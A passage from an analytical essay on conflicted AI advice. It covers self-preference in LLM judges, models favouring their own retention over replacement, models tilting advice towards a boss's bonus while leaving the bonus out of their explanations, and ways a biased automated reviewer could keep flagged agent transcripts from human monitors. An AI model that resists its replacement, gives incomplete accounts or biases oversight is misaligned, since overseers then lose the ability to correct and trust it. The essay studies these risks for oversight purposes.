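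Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results with another method in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They compared answers that two other AI models had scored as about equally good. They measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer regardless of the order, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored others' answers, and three were close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat favored its own answers most, by 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored others' answers most, by 23 points, and had also accepted its own replacement too readily.

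An overseer therefore can't assume that every model favors itself, or apply the same correction to all of them. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased models choose the better answer separately on five qualities, including accuracy and clarity, which reduced the bias by only 31.5% on average.

### Judging a relative

If A can't judge itself, the hospital might use another model from the same developer. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. But one of the two was always the judge's own answer, so this figure mixes family preference with self-preference.

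*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favor answers from their own model family, without letting any judge assess its own output. Judges from four older families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, compared pairs of answers from all four families in both orders, producing 9,312 judgments. On average, an answer received 55.1% support from a judge in its own family and 48.3% from the others. Judges from every family favored their own family's answers, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma).

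The simplest measure of family preference, which compares a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for the rest, would have been misleading because the families' answers differed in quality. Yi's answers were the weakest, and other judges gave them only 42.1% support. The Yi judge gave them 49.7%, which would have looked neutral on this measure. Qwen, which wrote the best answers, would have looked strongly biased.

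Part of the preference may come from familiarity. Language models assign probabilities to text, and these judges gave about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to answers from their own family. When the researchers accounted for this in their statistical analysis, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. They caution that this does not prove familiarity causes the preference.

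The effect is large enough to change decisions. When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Answer order was a bigger problem, since swapping the two answers changed the judge's pick in 55.4% of cases. A committee that checked only for family ties could miss this more basic fault.

Models that judge image captions show similar biases. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, collected about 1.3 million caption scores from 12 models. All 12 favored their own captions, and some favored captions from related models, perhaps because developers had reused components and training material. Combining scores from several models reduced the bias.

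### Is it only error?

The most serious objection to these findings is that poor judgment can look like bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Many earlier studies counted how often a model voted for its own answer when that answer was worse. But a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging other answers to it, so it could vote for its own because it can't tell which answer is right.

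One test of whether an AI judge favors its own answers uses questions on which its answer was worse than a rival's, and replaces that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge votes for the third model's answer just as often, it is making mistakes but not favoring itself. On a set of general instructions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers about 32%, so only about seven points can count as self-preference.

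The researchers repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the new baseline, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it supported its own inferior summaries less than it supported other models' inferior summaries.

This is a strong criticism of the earlier studies, and it should make overseers wary of any figure that lacks such a baseline. Some self-preference remains even with the baseline, as Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the excess on a multiple-choice knowledge test rose steadily with size, from 3 points for the smallest model to 19 for the largest. Many of the models they tested are small, and all are older than those in the medical study, so the excess could be larger in systems overseers use now.

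The medical study did not use this baseline, but its results allow a rough check. A judge that guessed would place its own answer at 4.5 on average, the middle of the eight places, so guessing would raise weak answers and lower strong ones. That could explain why both Qwen models moved their own poor answers up slightly, but not why GPT-5.6 Sol moved its answers from 4.7 to 1.7 or why Claude Opus 5 moved its excellent answers even higher. In the family study, guessing could explain the Yi judge's 49.7% support for Yi, but not the Qwen judge's 62.0% support for Qwen, whose answers got 54.4% from the other judges.

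The hospital can average out a judge's random errors by running more comparisons, but that won't remove a tilt. Suppose A and B are equally good and the committee runs 1,000 comparisons. A judge that guesses will give A about 500 wins, while a judge with a tilt of five percentage points toward A will give it about 550. With the tilted judge, further comparisons will only make the committee more confident in the wrong result.

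The remedies also differ, in line with Davis's distinction between competence and independence. If A approves bad answers because it can't recognise them, the hospital needs a more capable judge, since an equally weak one from another developer would do no better. An outside judge of the same ability would help if A approves the answers because they are its own.

When a model checks its own answers, its errors can be dangerous even if they don't come from self-preference, because it may be unable to spot bad answers to the same questions it answers badly. The hospital would then get the least warning where A is weakest. That is a reason to find a judge with different weaknesses, but it doesn't prove a conflict of interest.

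### The developer and the manager

The developer's commercial stake is harder to isolate, because related models are usually the same developer's products too. The closest evidence comes from the real-model version of Migliarini and colleagues' test. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but recommended Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, despite that model's stronger results. GPT-5.1 also favored GPT-5.2 over outside challengers, citing "ecosystem compatibility" among its reasons.

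Compatibility can be a real advantage, because a hospital that already uses one company's tools may find it easier to upgrade than to switch. The researchers could not tell whether the pattern came from what the models had learned about product families or from deliberate tuning. A better test would keep the candidate's answers and scores the same and change only which company profits from it.

An overseer can recognise the conflict without waiting for that test. The developer chooses the model's training data and often its instructions. If it also earns money when the hospital keeps A, its model's advice to keep A is conflicted even if nobody has measured a bias, just as a doctor's referral to a scanner the doctor owns is conflicted.

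The manager influences her AI assistant through instructions and training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can reward agreement. If the manager who bought A asks her assistant to explain why A is still the right choice, the committee may receive a well-written defence of her decision. An experiment by So and Imas tested the effect of reporting lines.

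Migliarini and colleagues' results also show how much instructions can change a recommendation. Telling one Qwen model to put the company's benefit ahead of its own interests lowered its reversal rate from 76.6% to 48.3%, and telling it to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32.1%. These instructions reduced the model's bias towards itself, but someone with a different aim could presumably write instructions that push the advice the other way. The committee would need to see the instructions to know whether that had happened.

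### Where developers already use their own models

AI models already do much of this judging. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are the most common AI judges in medical benchmarking studies. In their own study, the two OpenAI models had the largest self-preference. A hospital that used published rankings to choose between A and B could inherit that bias even if it didn't use an AI judge itself.

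Developers also use their own models to measure how far AI has taken over their research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", one step below full autonomy, means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

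Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make these ratings. A Claude model was therefore assessing how much Claude models had done, for a company with an interest in the answer. It is hard to say which answer the company would prefer, because a high figure advertises the product but could also alarm regulators. The records could also bias the ratings if they describe the AI's part in a task more fully than the human's.

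Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It thinks other developers could reproduce the index behind the 26% figure with third-party validation, Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It also plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Outside evaluators could test the index by having people and models from other families rate a sample of the same records. If all of them put the share near 26%, the source of the original ratings would matter much less.

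In an earlier outside review, in May, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and framing. The survey did not rely on ratings by a model, so METR's criticism is not evidence of AI bias. But a company can read its own evidence too generously whether people or models produce it.

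Anthropic depends on automated checks for its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions that month. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, which passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

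People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. If Claude models do the reviewing, even a small bias towards approving Claude's work could affect which cases people see. People could not detect that bias from the 50 cases they see, because the transcripts that the reviewer wrongly cleared would be missing. To detect it, they would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewer cleared.

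## Whether disclosure works when the adviser is an AI system

Suppose the hospital lets model A compare itself with model B and tells its committee that A has a stake in the result. The disclosure helps if the members then correct for A's bias. The hospital could also point out the conflict to A, hoping for fairer advice. Researchers tested both ideas in 2026, using online shopping, political conversations and a fictional company.

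### Labels on sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. Some used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books shown were "sponsored", so people unaffected by promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

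Participants then said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books it favored. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
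| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Chance alone would give 20%, so promotion added about 41 points without the disclosure and about 36 with it. Even if the true fall were 15.2 points, more than 60% of promotion's effect would remain. The researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, as part of a separate study, so differences between the two groups could also have affected the comparison.

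Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the labels but did not apply them to what the chatbot told them. In the transcripts, the chatbots often added caveats to unsponsored books or described them in a flat, perfunctory way, and these tactics predicted sponsored choices better than praise did. A label on a sponsored book also can't warn the reader about an unfair description of a different book. Similarly, a committee that expects A to praise itself could still miss the problems that A exaggerates in B.

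Human advisers in the coin-jar experiment gave worse advice after a disclosure. The chatbots used nearly the same tactics with and without the labels, so worse advice does not seem to be why the disclosure failed. Some chatbots did adopt one new tactic with the labels, presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

At the end, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the whole experiment and let them change their minds. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, both among people who had seen the labels and among those who had not. Both groups apparently learned something from the full explanation that the labels had not made clear.

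### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a much fuller disclosure on 1,500 British adults. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot did not have access to which disclosure the participant had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments to it.

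One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, which told it to change the person's mind without revealing that aim.

| Disclosure | Average rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| The chatbot is an AI | 13.1 points |
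| The chatbot is an AI, with its aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had little to learn from the label, since at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. That rule would not help the hospital committee, which already knows this because it asked for an AI comparison.

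In an older experiment, reported in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), people could earn more by lying about a die roll. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who got no advice reported 4.22 on average, and people who read advice encouraging them to lie, written by the early language model GPT-2, reported 4.99. Telling people that an AI had written the advice did not detectably weaken its effect here either. However, the advice gave them an excuse to do something profitable, so they had less reason to discount it than a hospital would.

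The fuller card gave people new information. They silently argued with the chatbot more, and the card's estimated effect was protective for all 60 policies in the study. But half of the shift in opinion remained, even though people had read the chatbot's instructions before its first message.

Some of that remaining shift may reflect good reasons rather than bias, because the chatbot relied on facts and evidence. The experiment did not separate the two. The book experiment is clearer on this point because the software chose the sponsored books at random, so their sponsorship was no reason to prefer them.

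Several differences could explain why one disclosure halved the effect and the other barely reduced it. The book readers got a warning and labels, while the third group in the British study saw the exact instructions. People can also draw on their own opinions when arguing about a flat tax, but may know only what the chatbot tells them about an unfamiliar novel. And the confidence interval in the book study is wide enough to include a useful reduction. An experiment that tested both kinds of disclosure on the same choice could separate these explanations.

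Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also can't tell which part of the card mattered, since it combined the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal. The concealment may have annoyed people more than the aim did. A hospital that discloses ordinary, harmless instructions might get a smaller effect. The effect could also fade as people get used to such notices.

### Professional overseers

None of these experiments tested professional overseers. A hospital committee has more time and expertise than a volunteer choosing a novel, and it can ask for the data behind a recommendation. But the expert reviewers at the medical journal did not change their scores when they saw authors' conflicts of interest.

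Overseers may also misjudge how much AI input has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants said they were. The summaries often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. These people were already sceptical, so a disclosure that only made them more sceptical might not have helped.

The hospital could ask each committee member to write down a provisional decision before reading A's comparison. Any later change would show roughly how much the comparison had influenced them, but not whether it had improved their decisions.

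Researchers could test this directly by giving experienced overseers past cases in which the better system is known, along with a recommendation from a biased AI. They would give a full disclosure to half of the overseers, chosen at random, and count the wrong decisions in each group. The test should include cases in which the AI's recommendation is correct, because a disclosure that made overseers reject all AI input could do more harm than the bias.

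### Telling the model about the conflict

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) studied how a model's advice changes when its boss has a financial stake in the decision. Eight models advised a fictional chemicals company on spending, such as whether to continue a research programme that cost $75,000 a quarter. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the company was $30,000 short of the target, so cutting the research would secure the bonus. In the other half, it was already above the target.

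The models had instructions to be objective and to consider long-term value. The researchers varied whether a model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and measured the share of the budget it recommended cutting.

When the bonus was at stake, models cut an extra 8.1 percentage points of the budget if they reported to the chief executive and an extra 4.3 if they reported to the auditor. A company about to miss a target might have good reasons to save money whoever asks for advice, so the researchers used the difference, 3.8 points, as their estimate of the effect of reporting to the person who gets the bonus.

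This main result is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the reporting line had no effect, was 0.065 on a one-sided test and 0.129 on a two-sided test.

A follow-up with four models provides stronger support. Every model reported to the chief executive, but the bonus would go either to him or to another executive. The extra cuts were 12.2 points when he would get the bonus and 4.2 points when the other executive would. The models showed no such pattern when advising on equipment purchases, which would not have affected that year's operating income or the bonus.

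These results may not apply to the best current systems. The eight models included older or smaller ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 3 Mini, and the researchers used pilot tests to choose a mix of models they did and did not expect to respond strongly. All but three of the models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) cut significantly more when their boss's bonus was at stake.

The researchers then added a sentence or two to the instructions of models that reported to the chief executive. Without the added text, the four models still available for this test cut an extra 9.7 points when the bonus was at stake.

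| Addition to the instructions | Change in the 9.7-point effect | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| An outside auditor will review the advice | +1.4 points | −4.4 to +7.0 |
| Identify and state any conflicts of interest first | −2.4 points | −7.8 to +3.0 |
| Consider all stakeholders | +0.6 points | −4.6 to +5.7 |
| The bonus is a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice | −7.8 points | −11.8 to −3.7 |

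Asking the models to find the conflict themselves reduced the effect by about 25%, but the interval includes zero reduction. Telling them that the bonus was a conflict and that they should disregard it reduced the effect by 81%, to 1.9 points, which was still statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers collected the original results in April and tested this instruction in July, so changes to the models in between could account for part of the difference.

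The instruction that worked best requires somebody to know about the conflict and want to remove it. A chief executive who wants the bonus has little reason to add that instruction. Similarly, the hospital should not leave A's instructions to the manager who chose A. The committee could write them, or at least approve them.

The experiment also did not test whether people who read a model's statement of its conflicts would discount its advice. Such a statement might also be incomplete. In one trial, a model calculated in its recorded reasoning that cutting the research would secure the bonus, and added that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. In its explanation to the chief executive, it recommended the cut because of risks to the project and did not mention the bonus. A short explanation can omit things without any intent to conceal them, as So and Imas caution. In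 other trials, the explanation mentioned the bonus, but as a reason to make the cut.

Automated checks may not solve this problem. When three AI judges assessed whether explanations acknowledged a conflict, their agreement was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Telling a judge whose work it is grading

Some disclosures can make a model's judgment worse. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling an AI judge whether it is grading its own work. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models had written none of the sentences, so a judge could not recognise its own selections by their writing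 style.

Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The researchers then labelled each selection as the judge's own or another model's, with half of the labels false. On average, judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them.

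All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

The effect was smaller when the models graded research proposals on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues found slightly less self-preference when judges could see the models' names. A name may have a different effect from the words "your own" because a model may not connect the name with itself.

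These results suggest that the committee should know which model wrote each answer, but that an AI judge usually should not. If the judge has to know, the hospital could first test it by showing it the same answers under both labels. An instruction to ignore the label might help, as naming the bonus did in So and Imas's study, but Chae and colleagues did not test one.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

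An overseer needs at least four pieces of information about AI input: which model produced it, how that model is connected to the decision, what instructions it had, and how biased it has been on similar questions. In the hospital's case, the notice might look like this, using invented figures.

| Item | Vague notice | Useful notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An AI system assisted with this comparison | Model A, in the version released on September 1, wrote this comparison |
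| Tie to the decision | The developer may have an interest | A is one of the two candidates, and its developer earns $400,000 a year if the hospital keeps it |
| Instructions | The model was asked to be objective | The full instructions are attached. The manager who bought A wrote them |
| Measured bias | AI can make mistakes | In 1,000 similar comparisons, A recommended keeping the existing system 60% of the time when told it was that system, and 45% of the time when told it was an outsider |

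The model's name is of little use alone, but the committee needs it to look up the rest. The exact version matters because successive versions can differ greatly, as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did in Migliarini and colleagues' test. The main reason to disclose the instructions is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result.

The bias figure has to come from similar questions because a model can be biased on one question and not another. In So and Imas's experiment, the same bonus affected advice about research and marketing but not about equipment. The test should also use the same instructions as the real comparison, since instructions can change the bias.

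An average bias is still less useful than separate error rates for each possible recommendation. Suppose the hospital has 200 past cases in which the right choice later became clear. Keeping the old system was right in 100 of them, and replacing it was right in the other 100.

| Judge | Recommended keeping, when keeping was right | Recommended keeping, when replacing was right | "Keep" advice that was right | "Replace" advice that was right |
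|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside model | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Model A | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 69% | 86% |

A recommended keeping the old system in 130 cases and was right in 90 of them, or 69%. It recommended replacement in 70 cases and was right in 60, or 86%. So the committee should trust A less than the outside model when A recommends keeping itself, but more when A recommends its own replacement. The committee can't learn this from a notice that only mentions a conflict of interest.

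Few hospitals will have 200 cases with a known right answer. A hospital without them can still measure how much A's advice changes with its role, but not how often the advice is right. Measuring the change precisely also takes many cases. If A recommends keeping the old system about half the time, and the hospital uses 100 separate cases for each role, the difference between the roles has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 cases for each role, the margin is about 4 points.

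None of the experiments above gave recipients a figure for the adviser's bias, so they can't show whether a committee would use one correctly. Some members might correct too little for the bias, as recipients usually did in the human experiments, and others might ignore A entirely.

### Who could verify it

A disclosure about an AI system can mislead because it depends on what the company or manager using the system reports. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of a chatbot's purpose should be binding and open to audit. The hospital could check some of the items itself but would need help with others.

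| Item | Who has the evidence | How the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The developer or the service that runs the model | Compare its own records with the provider's |
| Commercial tie | The developer and the hospital's purchasing office | Read the contracts |
| Shared training data or ancestry | The developer | Use an outside evaluator with access to the training records |
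| Instructions from the hospital | The hospital's IT department | Save the exact text automatically with each answer |
| Hidden instructions from the developer | The developer | Use an outside auditor |
| Measured bias | Whoever ran the tests | Repeat some of the tests |

Even the name of the model can be hard to verify. So and Imas used their models through an online service and recorded the names it returned, but they warn that the model behind a name may have changed. By July, two of the models they had used in April were no longer available for a planned comparison. A hospital may be unable to repeat an old bias test for the same reason, so it should save the original answers.

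Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of chatbots' instructions and behaviour. An audit of the instructions alone would miss biases that come from training. The hospital can look for those biases by changing only A's connection with the result and comparing the answers, much as So and Imas propose testing whether a model's advice shifts when its boss has a stake. The hospital doesn't need the developer's secrets for this test. However, a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, and a developer that tests its own model has an interest in finding little bias.

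A verified notice might also influence the people who choose the AI adviser. Human advisers who had to disclose a conflict often avoided the conflict when they could. A can't give up its connection with the decision, but the manager can ask an unconnected model to do the comparison. The British participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also judged the campaign behind it more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it. A manager who expects a similar reaction from the committee has a reason to choose an unconnected model, if one is available and good enough.

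## What a ban on conflicted AI input would require

A ban would stop the hospital's manager from using A's comparison, which a disclosure rule allows as long as the committee gets a proper notice. Whoever writes the ban has to specify which models, decisions and kinds of AI input it covers, who is responsible for a breach, and what happens when nobody else can give the advice.

### Two draft rules

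The Stark law stops doctors from sending patients to businesses in which they have a stake. A similar rule for AI systems, the self-recommendation rule, might read:

> An overseer may not use a model's recommendation on whether to deploy, restrict, retrain, replace or shut down that model.

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act stops audit firms from selling services that would leave them checking their own work. The matching self-grading rule might read:

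> An overseer may not use an AI system's grade of a model if that system materially helped to build the model or advised on building it.

Each draft needs definitions.

| | Self-recommendation rule | Self-grading rule |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | The model the decision is about, any version made from it, and its direct predecessor and successor | Any system that wrote training data or code for the model, scored its answers during training, or advised on its design |
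| Covered decision | Deployment, restriction, retraining, replacement or shutdown | Whether the model passed a test that affects one of those decisions |
| Barred input | A recommendation, or a ranking that amounts to one | A score, a pass or fail, or a summary that replaces the test results |
| Exceptions | Reports of the model's own faults, records that others can check, and emergencies | Trivial help, tests with an answer key, and a proven shortage of other capable graders |
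| Sanction | The overseer has to decide again without the input, and pays a fine if it knew or should have known | Nobody may rely on the grade, and whoever relied on it pays a fine on the same condition |

Both drafts bind the people who use the input, because a model has no money or licence to lose. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that chatbots should meet the standard of loyalty that lawyers and doctors owe their clients. He similarly argues that in practice the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy them.

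The sanctions copy those of the Stark law. However, cancelling a decision can do harm in a way that refusing a payment usually doesn't. Suppose A reports that it has been giving wrong drug doses and recommends that it be restricted, and the committee restricts it. If breaching the ban cancelled the restriction, A would go back into service. So a restriction should stay in force while the committee decides again.

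Most disputes about the self-grading rule would concern the word "materially". By Anthropic's count, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, so recent Claude models probably helped build their successors. A strict reading could therefore bar Anthropic from grading new models with its recent ones. A numerical threshold, such as 5% of the training data, would be easier to check, but a small amount of data can affect a model more than a large amount of routine code.

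### Do the premises hold?

The case for a ban rests on five premises: the adviser's stake biases the advice, recipients can't correct for the bias, case-by-case review is too burdensome or unreliable, adequate advice is available elsewhere, and the conflict does not return in a less visible form.

The evidence of bias is much stronger for the self-recommendation rule. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, some models usually reversed their advice in their own favor but others rarely did, so a general ban would cover some models with little bias of this kind. A regulator could exempt models with low reversal rates, but it would have to test every new version because the rate can change sharply between versions.

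The evidence for the self-grading rule is indirect. None of the self-preference studies tested whether a model that wrote training code for another model later graded that model too leniently. A researcher could test this by having a judge model grade two equally good models, only one of which it had helped to build. For now, the stronger argument for the rule is that a model that missed a flaw in the training data while writing it may miss the same flaw when grading the trained model.

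The second premise is plausible but unproven here, because the disclosure experiments did not test professional overseers.

Case-by-case review is more promising for AI systems than for doctors, because the hospital can ask for A's advice in both roles, as Migliarini and colleagues did, and discard the advice if it changes. This could justify an exception for advice that stays the same. But advice can be the same in both roles and still be wrong. The check also misses any bias that doesn't depend on the stated role, such as a preference for A's own style of writing, so the exception is safer when A compares scores than when it reads and judges answers.

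### Finding another adviser

The fourth premise is the hardest to meet if A is more capable than the alternatives. In the invented figures from the last section, A gave the wrong advice in 50 of 200 past cases. Suppose the only outside model the hospital can get is less accurate but equally likely to err in either direction.

| Adviser | Wrongly recommends replacing, out of 100 | Wrongly recommends keeping, out of 100 | Total errors |
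|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Weaker outside model | 30 | 30 | 60 |

At the hospital, a ban would lead to 20 more wrongful replacements and 10 fewer cases of wrongly keeping a system. That is worthwhile only if wrongly keeping a system does more than twice as much harm as wrongly replacing one. This might be true of a system that gives dangerous medical advice, but probably not of one that only books meeting rooms.

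Even independent investigators sometimes use the developer's models. METR investigated after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers. A broad ban might be expensive, because someone else would have had to pay for an investigation on that scale. The case doesn't show that METR's findings were biased or that no other model could have done the work.

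A rival developer's model would normally satisfy both drafts, because it is not the model under review and did not help to build it, but its developer may have a stake in the decision. In the hospital's decision, B's developer makes a sale if A loses, so its models are as conflicted as those of A's developer. A model from a third developer with no product in the comparison is a better source. But when the decision is whether to restrict a leading model, nearly every competitor could gain.

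It is unclear how much a rival's stake would affect its model's advice, or in which direction, since FDA advisers with ties to a competitor tended to favor the drug under review. An overseer that can't find a neutral model could ask two models with opposite stakes. If a model from A's family finds A unsafe, or one from B's developer prefers A, the advice goes against the developer's interest and deserves more weight. If each model favors its own developer's product, the overseer has learned little and needs a person to decide.

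Rival models may also share weaknesses if they were trained on similar material, and a developer may refuse to send confidential test results to a competitor's servers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could do the review on the developer's own computers, but it might be less capable.

### How barred input can return

Just as the Stark law covers shares that a doctor's family holds, a ban on conflicted AI input has to cover input that reaches a decision indirectly, even when nobody is trying to get around the rule.

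Summaries are the most likely way around a ban. Suppose the hospital bars A from making recommendations but lets it summarise its own records for an outside model, which then makes the recommendation. Of the 1,000 records, 50 describe serious mistakes, and A's summary leaves out 10 of those. The outside model may assess the other 40 perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because it has no information about the missing 10.

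A reviewer can check the summary against a random sample of the original records. The reviewer would have to read about 260 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 missing mistakes. If A had left out 40, about 70 would be enough. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect large omissions, but detecting small ones takes much more reading.

Conflicted input could also come from sibling models. The self-recommendation rule covers A's direct predecessor and successor but not a smaller model that A's developer trained separately. The self-grading rule covers the smaller model only if that model helped build A. If the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured in older models also exists in current ones, both drafts leave a gap. A wider definition of the covered model would close the gap but make a replacement harder to find.

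Shared tools are harder to deal with, because the outside model might use a search tool that runs on A or a set of test questions that A wrote. A rule that barred advice after any contact with A would leave very little advice lawful. The rule could instead require a record of what each AI system contributed to the advice. It could then bar the advice only if A chose the evidence, graded it or drew the conclusion, and allow it if A only corrected the spelling.

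### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Before asking for exceptions, an overseer could try to remove the conflict. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) sets out an order for doing this. He argues that developers of AI assistants owe their long-term users the duties of a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests first. Because a developer controls how its assistant responds to users, it has a conflict if it earns more when they stay longer.

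Under the sequence Lange takes from fiduciary law, the developer must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that its commercial interest doesn't shape its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

Lange proposes four measures to neutralise the conflict without removing it. The developer would separate the staff responsible for user engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, have outsiders review its training methods, keep records of the reasons for its decisions, and make identifiable people responsible for them. He thinks the conflict is harder to neutralise than in finance, where an adviser's commission is separate from her advice. A developer may train an assistant to increase engagement, and the commercial interest then helps to produce the advice itself.

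The hospital can follow the same order, first eliminating the conflict by choosing an unconnected judge. If there is none, it can try to neutralise A's bias by hiding names, reversing roles or changing the instructions. The evidence suggests these steps only partly work. One model in Migliarini and colleagues' test still reversed its advice in about a third of scenarios even when told to accept replacement. If A did the same, the hospital would not have neutralised the conflict under Lange's test and should stop asking A.

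However, his theory covers developers and the people who come to rely on their assistants over weeks or months, so it may not apply to a committee that makes a single decision. It is also limited when a developer decides whether to release its own model, because the developer is then the overseer too, and there is no separate user to whom it owes loyalty.

Lange also treats a conflict as a breach even if nobody is harmed and the judgment is correct. That makes sense for a trustee, who can usually be replaced. An overseer also has to care about accuracy, and a weaker judge with no conflict may be wrong more often.

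For the hospital, too, "cease" could mean either to stop asking A for advice or to stop using A. If nobody can assess A without A's help, the first option leaves the committee to decide with little information. The second means losing A's benefits, but a hospital that can't check a system without relying on that system's output has a good reason not to use it for dangerous work.

Erickson offers similar remedies without ranking them, saying that a chatbot's conflicts should be disclosed, eliminated or used as grounds for refusing to answer. Refusal would resemble recusal, and A's developer could train A to decline any request to compare itself with a competitor. That would make a ban easier to follow but would not supply the missing advice.

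### Five cases

The drafts mostly bar judgments, so they have to separate evidence from recommendations. Evidence here means a record the overseer can check without trusting A, such as a log that the hospital's own server keeps. A recommendation is advice about what to do. Grades and summaries fall in between because they replace the record with a judgment.

A mixed rule could admit evidence with a disclosure, bar recommendations, and admit grades and summaries only after someone unconnected had checked them. The table compares this rule with a disclosure rule and with a ban on all conflicted input, which is broader than either draft.

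| Case | Ban on all conflicted input | Disclosure rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
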